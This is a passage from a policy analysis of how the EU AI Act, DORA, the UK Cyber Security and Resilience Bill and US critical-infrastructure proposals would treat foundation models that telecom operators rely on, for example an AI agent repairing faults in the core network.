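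The telecom examples are clear enough, but they omit the most difficult case, an agent that diagnoses a fault and reconfigures the core. A tool that sorts trouble tickets (records of faults and repairs) does not change the network, and one that predicts load also leaves the decision to someone else. "Network optimisation" could perhaps include such an agent, but the example describes adapting the network to customers' needs, which sounds less dangerous.

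The electricity examples are hard to reconcile even with each other. Anomaly detection is high-risk if it supports decisions on grid stability. Another anomaly detector is not, because staff check its results, which help to improve operations later. That distinction would work if the second tool were used only for later analysis, but the Commission also says it detects anomalies while the grid is operating. The imbalance forecasts are not high-risk either, even though the Commission accepts that bad forecasts could affect grid stability and lead to supply problems.

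If the Commission treated telecom like the stricter electricity example, a model that detects anomalies in a mobile core and helps engineers decide whether to shut part of it down would probably be high-risk. One good reason to treat the sectors differently is that a badly controlled power grid can damage equipment and injure people directly, while a bad telecom configuration usually just stops the service. But the Commission does not give this reason, and it does not consistently require direct physical damage. One of its high-risk road examples is a translation tool that helps a control centre talk to drivers, which protects people only by helping them communicate.

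### Why emergency calls matter

Operators have an interest in keeping the high-risk category small. Their trade associations, GSMA and ETNO (now Connect Europe), have pressed for this since the 2023 negotiations over the Act.

The case for a narrow category is fairly strong for most telecom AI. A mistake in a load forecast may slow connections but is unlikely to injure anyone. Operators must already manage their systems' risks under NIS2, whether or not those systems use AI. Extra paperwork could also delay tools that prevent outages, which would make networks less safe. The revised Act supports part of this argument. Under a new Article 6(1a), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation are not safety components.

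The best objection is that people use telecom networks to call for help. If a bad configuration stops emergency calls, someone having a heart attack may wait longer for an ambulance, even though no mast or server is damaged. A phone can often place an emergency call over another operator's network, but this depends on the phone detecting that its own network has failed, which it may not do if part of the core fails while the masts keep transmitting.

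The Commission has accepted much the same reasoning for roads. In its traffic-control example, blocked ambulances are among the harms that make the system high-risk. Under a separate part of the Act's Annex III, AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching help is also high-risk. It would be odd to regulate that AI but not software that can stop all emergency calls from arriving.

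The objection became stronger in July 2026, when the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. Article 6(1b) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats AI systems as safety components if their failure "would endanger health and safety", despite the exclusion for optimisation and automation. It does not require damage to the infrastructure itself. The Commission had published its draft guidelines in May, before this wording became law.

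The Commission could reply that Recital 55 deals specifically with infrastructure and stresses direct protection. But a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it, and Recital 55 itself mentions the health and safety of people as an alternative to physical integrity. An operator has a better defence in the word "would". Most network faults do not stop emergency calls, so it could argue that its tool's failure only might endanger someone. That argument is plausible for a tool that adjusts individual radio masts, but much less convincing for an agent with permission to change the systems that route every call.

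### The control centre under the Act

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, neither version of the invented control centre is probably high-risk, whether an engineer approves each change (version A) or an agent applies it directly (version B), because both restore service and neither directly protects the physical network. If no member state has identified the operator as a critical entity, the guidelines would not classify either version as high-risk, whatever it does.

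The result could change if the agent also monitored the temperature in equipment rooms and shut down overheating machines. That function would protect people and property, much like the fire alarm in the European Commission's example. The operator might not avoid the rules by splitting the agent into several small programs, because the Commission assesses linked components as a whole when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

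Suppose the operator is a critical entity and a court applies the failure test to emergency calls. Version B would probably be high-risk if the agent could change the core. Version A might be too, because the Commission's general position is that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list, since the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 6(3) would probably not exempt version A, because its model recommends a specific change, which is more than preparatory work.

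This result is awkward because most people would consider the engineer's check in version A an important difference. The Commission itself excludes the power-outage warning system partly because it does not act by itself. The Commission also tells providers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, though it means one that protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. An automatic rollback that restores the old configuration within seconds might therefore count for less than it should.

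A better test for telecom would consider both what an AI system is used for and what it is allowed to do. It could cover systems that can change core network functions without prior approval, and leave out tools that only sort tickets or predict load. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new Act if they meet the legal conditions, including a sufficiently serious risk. Adding this use would be a much smaller step than declaring a foundation model critical infrastructure, and it would cover open-weight models in the operator's data centre as well as hosted ones.

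High-risk status would also require a model supplier to agree to help an operator comply, which the operator may lack the bargaining power to secure on its own. An operator that builds its own fault-repair system would usually be the system's provider under the Act. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, so the developer of an open-weight model could also have to cooperate. Under the 2026 amendments, a breach of this duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

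This would not force a provider to supply a model for a high-risk system, and the agreement would not guarantee that the model stayed available. The Act's high-risk rules deal mainly with whether a system is safe to use, and much less with what happens to a country when several operators lose the same supplier.

### Later dates and unfinished guidelines

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

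The main reason was that companies lacked technical standards to help them comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing classification guidelines, as the privacy association IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports, and published only a draft, on 19 May.

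The Commission does not appear to have adopted the final guidelines as of early December 2026. It extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and said it would adopt them by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The final text could still change the telecom examples or take account of Article 6(1b). It would not bind the courts, but national authorities would probably use it as a starting point.

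Systems already in use get further relief. If an operator lawfully puts version B into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only after a significant change to its design. It is unclear whether replacing the foundation model would count as such a change. The new model might diagnose faults quite differently while the rest of the software stayed the same. The question is likely to come up often, since a provider may retire a model version after about a year. If replacements did not count, an operator could keep an old system outside the rules while changing its most important part every year.

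### The separate category for powerful models

The AI Act also directly regulates some foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, whatever customers do with them. Since August 2025, providers have had to give companies that build on these models information about what the models can do and where they fail, although there are exceptions for open-source models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the rules cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is established.

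The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission but can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, using criteria such as its size, benchmark performance and number of users.

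The threshold does not measure how much telecom networks depend on a model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need roughly 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. Every control centre in Europe could rely on that model without triggering the presumption, while a much larger model would trigger it even if no operator had ever used it.

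There are good reasons to classify by capability here. A very capable model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon, whatever its provider meant it for, and a dangerous flaw could spread into thousands of applications. The provider can also estimate the computing power used for training before training ends, when it knows little about future customers, so a test based on use would come too late for some of these dangers.

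Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part of the code on internal responsibility. Under that part, providers must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides independent assurance, and must give those people enough money, staff, computing power and information.

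Some of the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk could benefit telecom networks. Recital 110 includes "disruptions of critical sectors" among possible systemic risks, and providers must consider risks from the use of their models as well as their development. But the legal definition ties systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities, so it does not fit well when a model unexpectedly goes offline or gives one operator a bad diagnosis. Providers also have no specific duty to find out which control centres depend on their models or to keep old versions available for them.

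The number of users is not a good measure of dependence either. Under the Act's criteria, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. Thirty large operators would add only thirty to that total, even if their networks served most of Europe.

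## The case for designating individual suppliers

The AI Act's count of business users is a poor guide to which networks depend on a provider, but EU financial law has a better method. Since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial companies have had to list their technology contracts for their supervisors, who use the lists to find suppliers that many of these companies rely on. Supporters of designation want a similar system for telecom, in which a regulator would directly supervise any model provider that enough operators depended on.

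One argument for designating individual suppliers concerns bargaining power. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful and in a worse position to prevent harm. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, but small telecom operators face the same imbalance when they negotiate contracts. The other argument is that no operator, however large, can see whether its rivals depend on the same provider.

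### How the EU does it in finance

The financial law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA. Each company's register records what it buys, which of its functions the service supports and, for the important functions, which subcontractors are involved. Three EU authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, collect the registers and decide which suppliers are critical. Article 31 tells them to consider:

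- how badly financial services would suffer if the supplier had a large-scale failure, given the number of its financial customers and the size of their assets;
- how important those customers are to the financial system;
- how far they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors;
- how hard the supplier would be to replace, either because there are few real alternatives or because moving to one would be slow, costly or risky.

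A 2024 Commission regulation sets numerical thresholds for some of these criteria. One test is whether a supplier supports critical functions at 10% or more of the financial companies of a given type. The authorities then look more closely at the suppliers that pass. They notified each supplier they considered critical and let it respond before making a final decision, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

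On 18 November 2025, EU authorities named 19 companies that they would supervise as suppliers to banks. The list includes cloud companies such as AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, data centre companies such as Equinix, consultancies such as Accenture, and three telecom companies, Orange, Deutsche Telekom and Colt. No one supervises OpenAI in this way for the services it supplies to Orange.

None of the companies on that list is there mainly for developing foundation models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are all absent. Their absence is weak evidence that banks don't depend on them, because the registers covered contracts as of spring 2025, and a bank that gets a model through a cloud company may list the cloud company as its supplier. The authorities have to update the list every year, and they could add a model provider without changing the law, because DORA's definition of a technology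 service is broad enough to cover a hosted model.

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. The overseer can demand documents, question staff, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to the supplier's security or its use of subcontractors. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million over six months.

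The overseer cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation, but it can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial companies to suspend or end their contracts with the supplier. That power would be awkward to use in telecom, because ordering several operators to stop using the model that ran their control centres could cause the kind of outage the regulator wanted to prevent, unless every operator had a working fallback.

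### The British power to name critical suppliers

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow similar designations outside finance. It would amend the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which implemented the EU directive that came before NIS2. Ministers' main example, a non-AI case, is the June 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs pathology labs for the National Health Service. The attack disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations in London. The existing regulations give regulators no power to impose security duties on a supplier like Synnovis.

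Clause 12 of the bill would create this power. The UK government's *Designating critical suppliers*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, sets out four conditions, all of which a supplier has to meet:

- It supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the same regulator already supervises under the NIS Regulations. That organisation can be an operator of an essential service, a digital service provider or a managed service provider.
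- It relies on network and information systems to do so.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential, digital or managed service.
- The disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in at least part of the UK.

The regulator must also consider whether customers could realistically get the service elsewhere during an incident, and whether other rules could deal with the risk. It has to consult the supplier and coordinate with other interested regulators. The supplier can appeal to a tribunal and can later ask the regulator to remove the designation.

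The word "directly" makes the British test narrower than DORA's, which counts subcontractors. Like the NIS2 rule on direct suppliers, the British test leaves out a developer whose model reaches the operator inside a vendor's software. The third condition would rarely apply to the developer of an open-weight model, since operators run their own copies. It also barely covers a hosted model that is online and secure but produces wrong outputs.

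A company also can't be designated a critical supplier for a service that the regulations already cover, such as cloud services. If a hosted model counts as a cloud service, a large provider would have security duties without any designation, but the Information Commission, which also handles data protection, would supervise it instead of Ofcom. Under the bill, cloud companies and other digital service providers that file a full report on a significant incident must also identify and notify the customers the incident has probably harmed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). An operator would then have a right to some of the information that it may not be able to get through a contract.

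A critical supplier's duties are still mostly unknown. The UK government will set them in later regulations, after a consultation, and has promised that they will be no stricter than the duties on the organisations already covered. Its examples are stronger defences, better management of the supplier's own supply chain and early notice of serious incidents. Regulators will be able to inspect and fine designated suppliers.

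The bill is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider it again on 7 December. But the power to designate suppliers will start only when the later regulations are in place, so the first designation will probably not happen soon.

### Whether a telecom operator's dependence counts

For telecom, the most important part of clause 12 may be the requirement that the supplier's customer come under the NIS Regulations. Public telecom operators mostly don't. The 2016 EU directive left them to telecom law, and the UK did the same, so Ofcom supervises their networks under the Communications Act.

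The "digital infrastructure" sector in the NIS Regulations covers certain internet functions, such as large exchange points where networks meet and the system that translates web addresses into numbers, but not phone networks. The bill adds data centres. When the bill reached the Lords in July 2026, the government gave a speech, reproduced by Westminster Brief, that described the scope of the regulations as "precise" and did not list telecom as a separate sector. The policy paper on critical suppliers does not mention telecom operators either.

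The most natural reading is therefore that a mobile network's dependence on a model provider doesn't count towards designation. Even if all of the country's mobile operators relied on the same model to run their core networks, Ofcom could not designate the model's provider on that basis.

Ofcom has some ways around this, because large operators do more than run networks. Suppose the UK operator in the invented control centre also rents space in a large data centre to hospitals, and uses the same hosted model to repair faults there and in its phone network. The data centre would come under the NIS Regulations, so Ofcom could consider the model provider's role there. Designating the provider might also benefit the phone network, since the provider would probably secure the same systems for both. But Ofcom would have to justify the designation by the harm to the data centre's customers, and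 could not count the harm to phone users, even if an outage cut off ten million phones.

Parliament could fix this by letting regulators count customers that have security duties under the Communications Act. It is probably too late to do so in this bill, since the two Houses are now considering only each other's amendments. Parliament could also put a similar power into telecom law. Ofcom could then also count the indirect suppliers that British operators must already consider under the 2022 security regulations.

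### The attempt to bring in AI developers

Several members of the House of Lords wanted the bill to cover AI developers explicitly. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on technology regulation, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes this as a probing amendment, which is meant to make a minister explain what a bill means. The two peers wanted to know whether the definition already included generative AI models, such as large language models and AI agents. If it did, a model provider would have duties regardless of which organisations used its models.

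The rules on digital services generally leave out small companies. Another of Kidron's amendments sought to let the Information Commission or the government's AI Security Institute bring in a small provider if its service posed a disproportionate risk. A minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already addressed a similar point in the Commons in February. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), he accepts that size is an imperfect proxy for risk and says the critical-supplier power is meant to cover important small providers.

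Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who has worked on machine learning, focused on the companies that use AI. His amendment would make digital service providers follow guidance from both the AI Security Institute and the Information Commission when they rely on an AI product. A later amendment by Clement-Jones, in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, refers to a proposed clause that would give the institute powers to set standards, inspect companies and enforce the rules.

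Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government in the autumn committee debate that the bill is technology-neutral and aimed at critical organisations. The government had made a similar argument in the Commons, where it called the bill "technology-agnostic" and said that regulators should deal with AI risks mainly where organisations use the technology, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). But in October it tabled an amendment on learning from AI security incidents, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports.

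The government's answer is reasonable for most sectors. A company that sells a sales chatbot does not become critical just because the chatbot uses AI, and a legal definition of AI would soon need revising. A technology-neutral law can still cover AI suppliers. If enough energy companies came to rely directly on one model provider, the energy regulator could consider designating it under clause 12.

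It works much less well for telecom, since a supplier can be critical to every phone network in the country without meeting the first condition. Dealing with risks at the point of use doesn't help either, because each operator can see only its own use. The government will have to report regularly on how the legislation is working. As a modest remedy, Lord Arbuthnot and Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that would also require the government to assess whether risks outside the legislation's scope undermine it. A telecom operator's reliance on a model provider would be a good example of such a risk.

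### An imagined telecom register

A telecom version of the financial method would start with a register. Suppose a country has five operators, and the regulator requires each to list every foundation model it uses.

| Operator | Share of subscribers | How it gets the model | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 35% | Calls provider X directly | Repairs faults in the core without approval |
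| Birch | 30% | Network vendor's software, which calls provider X | Drafts changes to the core for engineers to approve |
| Cedar | 20% | Calls provider X directly | Answers customers' questions |
| Elm | 10% | Runs an open-weight model itself | Repairs faults without approval |
| Oak | 5% | Systems integrator, which calls provider X | Repairs faults without approval |

A simple list of contracts would show provider X with two customers, Alder and Cedar, which together serve 55% of subscribers. But this counts Cedar's chatbot, which could fail without affecting any calls, and misses Birch and Oak, which use provider X through other companies. If the regulator follows DORA and counts only important functions, including those that involve subcontractors, it gets Alder, Birch and Oak, with 70% of subscribers. If it then leaves out Birch, whose engineers could still do the work themselves, the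 figure falls to 40%. All three figures are correct, and a regulator could defend any of them. The developer of Elm's model hardly matters to this count because Elm runs its own copy.

The 10% threshold used for finance would also have to change. The EU has thousands of financial companies, so a supplier that serves a tenth of them is unusual. In a country with five operators, one customer is 20% of operators, and Alder has 35% of subscribers. Nearly every provider that sold a control centre tool would therefore meet a 10% threshold. A telecom regulator could use a higher threshold, or EU countries could count operators across the bloc, which would be closer to how DORA works.

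Lord Ravensdale's amendment to the British bill would instead prevent a regulator from designating a supplier only because one essential operator, infrastructure company or public authority uses it, and would require the regulator to assess systemic risk. Such a rule would fit telecom badly, because losing Alder's network would be a national emergency even if the other four operators were unaffected. It makes sense for a small water company's software supplier.

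The regulator would need more than a list of names to apply the criteria:

| Criterion in finance | Telecom equivalent | Data that a regulator usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of a large failure | Subscribers, traffic and emergency calls affected | How soon service would suffer if the model stopped |
| Importance of the customers | Operators that other networks or the emergency services rely on | How the loss of a model would spread to those other networks |
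| Reliance for critical functions, directly or through subcontractors | Control of the core, fault repair | Which model is inside each product, and what it may change |
| Difficulty of replacement | Other models, or engineers working by hand | Results of tests in which the operator switches or goes without |

Regulators can fill in the middle column fairly well because they know how many subscribers each operator has and which companies others depend on. In the UK, BT answers emergency calls from every network before passing them to the police, fire or ambulance service, so it is much more important than one would guess from its number of customers.

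NIS2 and the British telecom rules require operators to assess their suppliers, but neither requires a standard list of models, tasks and subcontractors that a regulator could compare across companies. If Ofcom asked for such a list, operators would first have to find out from their network vendors which models the vendors' products contain.

The last entry is the hardest. Replacing provider X might take weeks, because Alder's engineers tuned their agent's instructions and software tools to one model and would have to run a new one on old faults before they could trust it with the core. Several companies do sell models of similar quality, and an engineer can redirect a request to a different one in minutes. The regulator could investigate by asking Alder to turn the model off for a weekend and measure how long repairs took.

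That test would probably settle whether to designate provider X. If Alder's engineers restored service almost as fast by hand, Alder's 35% share of subscribers would be very weak evidence of dependence. If manual repairs took ten times as long, the case for supervising the provider would be strong, especially if Oak had the same result.

A register would need frequent updates, since an operator can change models, or let an agent act without approval, between annual reports. It would also need good security, because a complete list of which model controls which network would be useful to an attacker.

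Some MPs suggested a more direct approach to concentration. An amendment in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) would have limited how many customers a managed service provider could have in one sector. If a similar limit of two applied to control centre models, provider X would have to turn away Alder, Birch or Oak. The limit would reduce the shared risk without inspections, but it would treat Oak, with 5% of subscribers, the same as Alder, with 35%, and could force an operator to use a worse model.

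### Cost

Under DORA, designated suppliers pay fees to cover the cost of their oversight, and the UK also plans to recover regulators' costs from the companies they regulate. A large model provider could easily afford this for one sector, but the same models are used across sectors, and each of the 12 sectoral regulators in the British regime would issue its own designation. The UK government wants regulators to coordinate. In one of its examples, the water and energy regulators designate the same supplier, and they share information and align their timetables but still send separate notices.

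A provider that faced overlapping questions from several regulators might decide that telecom was not worth the trouble, since operators are a small part of its business. It could exclude control centres in its terms of service. Operators would then have fewer models to choose from and would depend more on the providers that stayed. Giving each provider one lead regulator, as DORA does, would reduce this risk.

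Regulators need money and expertise too. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the House of Lords National Resilience Committee urged ministers in November to widen cyber regulation and ensure regulators have the resources to enforce it. Checking a model provider would require staff who understand both its systems and telecom networks, and few people do. Without them, a regulator could end up collecting paperwork that proves very little.

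### Whether operators would relax

Operators might also treat designation as an endorsement of the supplier. A procurement manager who knows that the state inspects provider X may spend less time checking it, even though the inspectors have never seen the operator's network. Ofcom has already found that some operators pay too little attention to supply-chain risks, and if their checks became much weaker, they would be of little use.

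Under DORA, a financial company remains fully responsible for its own compliance, whoever supervises its supplier. When the lead overseer makes recommendations to a supplier, national supervisors tell the financial companies about the risks that prompted them, and the companies must take those risks into account. A similar arrangement in telecom could improve operators' checks. For example, an operator that learned that provider X had not tested its backup data centre could ask the provider about it and would have good reason to improve its fallback.

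It is hard to predict how operators would behave. The danger that they would rely on the regulator's checks instead of doing their own is probably greatest for small operators, which have few people to check a model. It would help if the regulator published exactly what it had examined, because an inspection of a provider's security does not show whether the model can diagnose faults in a particular network.

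### Foreign companies

Most leading model providers are American, and a European regulator has limited power over a company whose staff and machines are elsewhere. DORA addresses this partly through rules on the supplier's customers. If the authorities designate a supplier from outside the EU, financial companies must stop using it unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. The overseers can also inspect premises outside the EU, but only if the supplier consents and the local authorities don't object.

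Designation works for suppliers that want to keep their European customers. A cloud company would be hurt badly if it lost every bank in the EU. A telecom regulator would have a weaker threat, because losing 30 telecom operators would matter much less to a model provider with millions of business customers.

The UK government has proposed other ways to reach foreign companies. Baroness Lloyd's amendments would let ministers restrict how important British organisations use a vendor's products on national security grounds, even if the vendor has no presence in the UK. The order would go to the customer, so it could keep out a dangerous product but not make the foreign provider improve it. The October amendment on AI incidents may go further. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article, describes it as a broad power to inspect and test AI companies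 anywhere in the world. A company with no British office could still refuse, and ministers would then have to decide whether to cut off its British customers.

Before the White House's June 2026 order to Anthropic, a European supervisor could have found out which operators would lose a control centre tool and made them practise working without it, although it could not have overruled the order itself. To do this, a regulator needs a register and its existing authority over operators, but it doesn't need to designate the provider.

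## The case for making AI a critical infrastructure sector

A regulator that designates suppliers one at a time has to know which operators depend on each of them. Some American groups would avoid this by having the president designate a whole industry as the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the broadest proposal.

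### The legal definition and CISA's test

Under the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, a system or asset is critical infrastructure only if its "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on the country. The word "incapacity" easily covers a model that goes offline. It applies less clearly to a model that stays online but misdiagnoses faults, though a lawyer could argue that such a model has lost its capacity to do the job.

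The definition does not settle when a group of assets should have a sector of its own. Congress asked for a way to decide this in its defence authorisation act for 2021, and CISA, the federal agency that coordinates infrastructure security, proposed a test with four parts:

1. The sector is a group of assets, systems or networks that do a shared job for the economy, the state or the public.
2. Disruption would have debilitating effects on national security, economic security, or public health or safety.
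3. Existing rules, policies and institutions do not adequately manage the risks across the sector.
4. The sector would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that comes with designation.

The test only helps the president decide. In April 2024, President Biden kept the list at 16 sectors in National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), adding neither space systems nor the bioeconomy (industries based on biological materials and processes), both of which CISA had proposed evaluating. Senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unusual enough to justify one.

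### How Americans for Responsible Innovation applies the test

For the first part of the test, Americans for Responsible Innovation includes in the AI sector any organisation, facility or technology whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. The sector would cover model developers, AI data centres, makers of specialised chips, platforms that deliver models to customers, and outside infrastructure built specially for AI, such as network links between AI data centres. A telecom operator with such links could therefore belong to the AI sector as well as the communications sector, which would cover the rest of its business.

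The evidence for the second part, that a disruption would be debilitating, mostly shows how many people use AI regularly. In one 2024 survey, 64% of federal employees used AI several times a week or daily, and in a 2025 survey, 51% of professional software developers used AI tools every day. Neither figure shows what would happen if AI stopped working. There is even less evidence for telecom. The report's discussion of communications explains how AI depends on networks (losing 0.1% of data packets can stall a training run, for instance), but gives no example of a network that would fail without a model.

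The third part requires a gap in existing rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that space already had regulators, while no authority manages AI's risks on the scale needed. It adds that AI's risks are unusual because attackers can corrupt training data or steal a model's parameters, and because a flaw in one widely used model could spread to everything built on it. This is a decent answer to the officials' objection to the bioeconomy, but a weaker one to their objection to space, because AI is also spread across many sectors, as much of the report describes.

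The dangers also affect different people. If a foreign government copies a developer's model, the developer loses valuable property and the United States may lose a military advantage, but a telecom operator can keep using the model to repair its network. Corrupted training data matters more to telecom because it could make a model give bad advice to every control centre that uses it.

The argument for the fourth part is stronger. An AI company protects its own systems from thieves and competitors, but it has little reason to protect other companies' systems, and it cannot match a foreign intelligence service alone. A government can warn the whole industry when one company is attacked.

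The group wants the president to issue a national security memorandum that would:

- give the AI sector its own lead agency, which would develop security standards with other agencies and industry;
- include AI in the national plan for managing infrastructure risks, which the government updates every two years;
- identify the "systemically important" AI companies and give them priority for government help;
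- direct the intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI and share what they can with companies;
- let the lead agency coordinate other federal powers, for instance to secure supplies or speed up building permits.

The memorandum would also bring the sector under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, but most of the other binding rules would need Congress. The group wants Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security standards, and suggests that Congress direct CISA to create a task force to audit AI data centres and develop enforceable standards with the companies. The group also wants money for security research. The president could therefore create the sector alone, but the measures most likely to force companies to change their behaviour would come later, if Congress agreed.

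### The narrower proposal for data centres

American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes designating only AI data centres as a 17th critical infrastructure sector. The think tank wants CISA to lead the sector, with more staff and money, and the federal government to set minimum standards for physical security and cybersecurity. It also calls for more data centres and electricity, so that work can move elsewhere when one site fails.

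Data centres are easier to define than the AI industry, and the threat to them is easier to demonstrate. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which the American Security Project describes as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. American data centres fall under several sectors with different lead agencies. Federal security rules for cloud services cover the systems that the government uses, but not most of those that private infrastructure companies use.

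Better-protected data centres would make an operator less likely to lose a hosted model because of a power cut or an attack. They would not help if the model were wrong or if its provider retired it. They would not have helped in June 2026 either, when Anthropic switched off two models because of a White House order.

The two proposals would cover different parts of the supply chain, depending on how an operator gets its model:

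| How the operator gets the model | Broad AI sector | Data centre sector |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the developer's hosted model | Developer, model and data centre | Data centre |
| Buys it through a cloud company | Developer, cloud platform and data centre | Data centre |
| Gets it inside a vendor's software | Developer; the vendor is a doubtful case | Data centre, if the vendor uses one built for AI |
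| Runs an open-weight model itself | Developer; the operator's own copy is a doubtful case | Probably nothing, unless the operator's servers count as an AI data centre |

The doubtful cases are network vendors, whose main purpose is to make equipment, and operators, whose main purpose is to run a network. Yet the model that changes settings in the core network could be inside a vendor's software or on an operator's servers.

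### What sector status does in the United States

Critical infrastructure status in the United States mostly gives an industry access to help, whereas adding an industry to NIS2 in Europe gives its companies legal duties and exposes them to fines. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, says in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the American status marks an industry as part of a function on which the population and economy depend. Companies in the sector can get security software, current threat intelligence, and help responding to incidents and staying in operation, often for free. The status also affects which industries agencies help first when resources are short.

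A sector's lead agency assesses risks, provides expertise and acts as the industry's everyday contact in government. GAO explains that the 2013 national plan for protecting infrastructure relies on partnership and voluntary information sharing. NSM-22 added minimum security requirements as a goal, and the American Security Project describes the lead agencies as having authority to set them. But NSM-22 is a presidential memorandum, which cannot by itself give an agency new legal power over private companies. Agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, and these differ a great deal between sectors.

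For a large AI developer, government intelligence is probably the most valuable benefit of critical infrastructure status. Anthropic and OpenAI can buy security software, but not classified information about a foreign government's plans to break into their systems. A telecom operator would benefit indirectly if this intelligence kept its AI provider's systems safe.

### What a separate sector would add for telecom

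Suppose the invented control centre is in the United States. Its operator already belongs to the communications sector, and the company that hosts its model arguably belongs to the information technology sector. CISA leads both sectors. If it also led a new AI sector, the operator and the provider would still deal with the same agency, though perhaps with different staff.

A new sector would still add a risk assessment of AI companies as a group, and a list of systemically important companies could include a provider that many control centres use. Americans for Responsible Innovation also complains that nobody maps the AI industry's assets. A map that included customers would give CISA something like the telecom register that a European supervisor would need. But sector status would not oblige operators to reveal which models they use, so CISA would have to rely on operators to volunteer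 this information or on another agency's powers.

Sector status also wouldn't require a provider to warn operators that a new model version is worse at diagnosing certain faults, or require an operator to keep enough engineers to run the network without the model. The communications sector would have to deal with staffing whether or not AI had its own sector.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing* that AI and telecom networks depend on each other. If a control centre reaches its hosted model over the network it is trying to repair, a serious fault could cut it off from the model just when the engineers need it. A separate connection or an on-site copy of an open-weight model would solve this, and the operator can arrange either without a change in the law. Joint planning would still help, because an AI provider may not know that its data centre relies on the damaged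 cable.

### ANCHOR-CI, a way to include AI companies without a new sector

CISA can already bring AI companies and operators together through the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). ANCHOR-CI replaces a system that, for about 20 years, let companies in each sector meet officials privately and give joint advice without the public notice and record-keeping normally required of federal advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security ended that system in March 2025. CISA published the replacement on 1 July 2026, and it will run for at least two years.

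ANCHOR-CI has four kinds of council: those that represent a sector, as before, and those that represent a region, an industry that fits no single sector, or a problem that affects several sectors. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official considers the cross-sector councils the most important and suggests AI threats as a possible subject for one.

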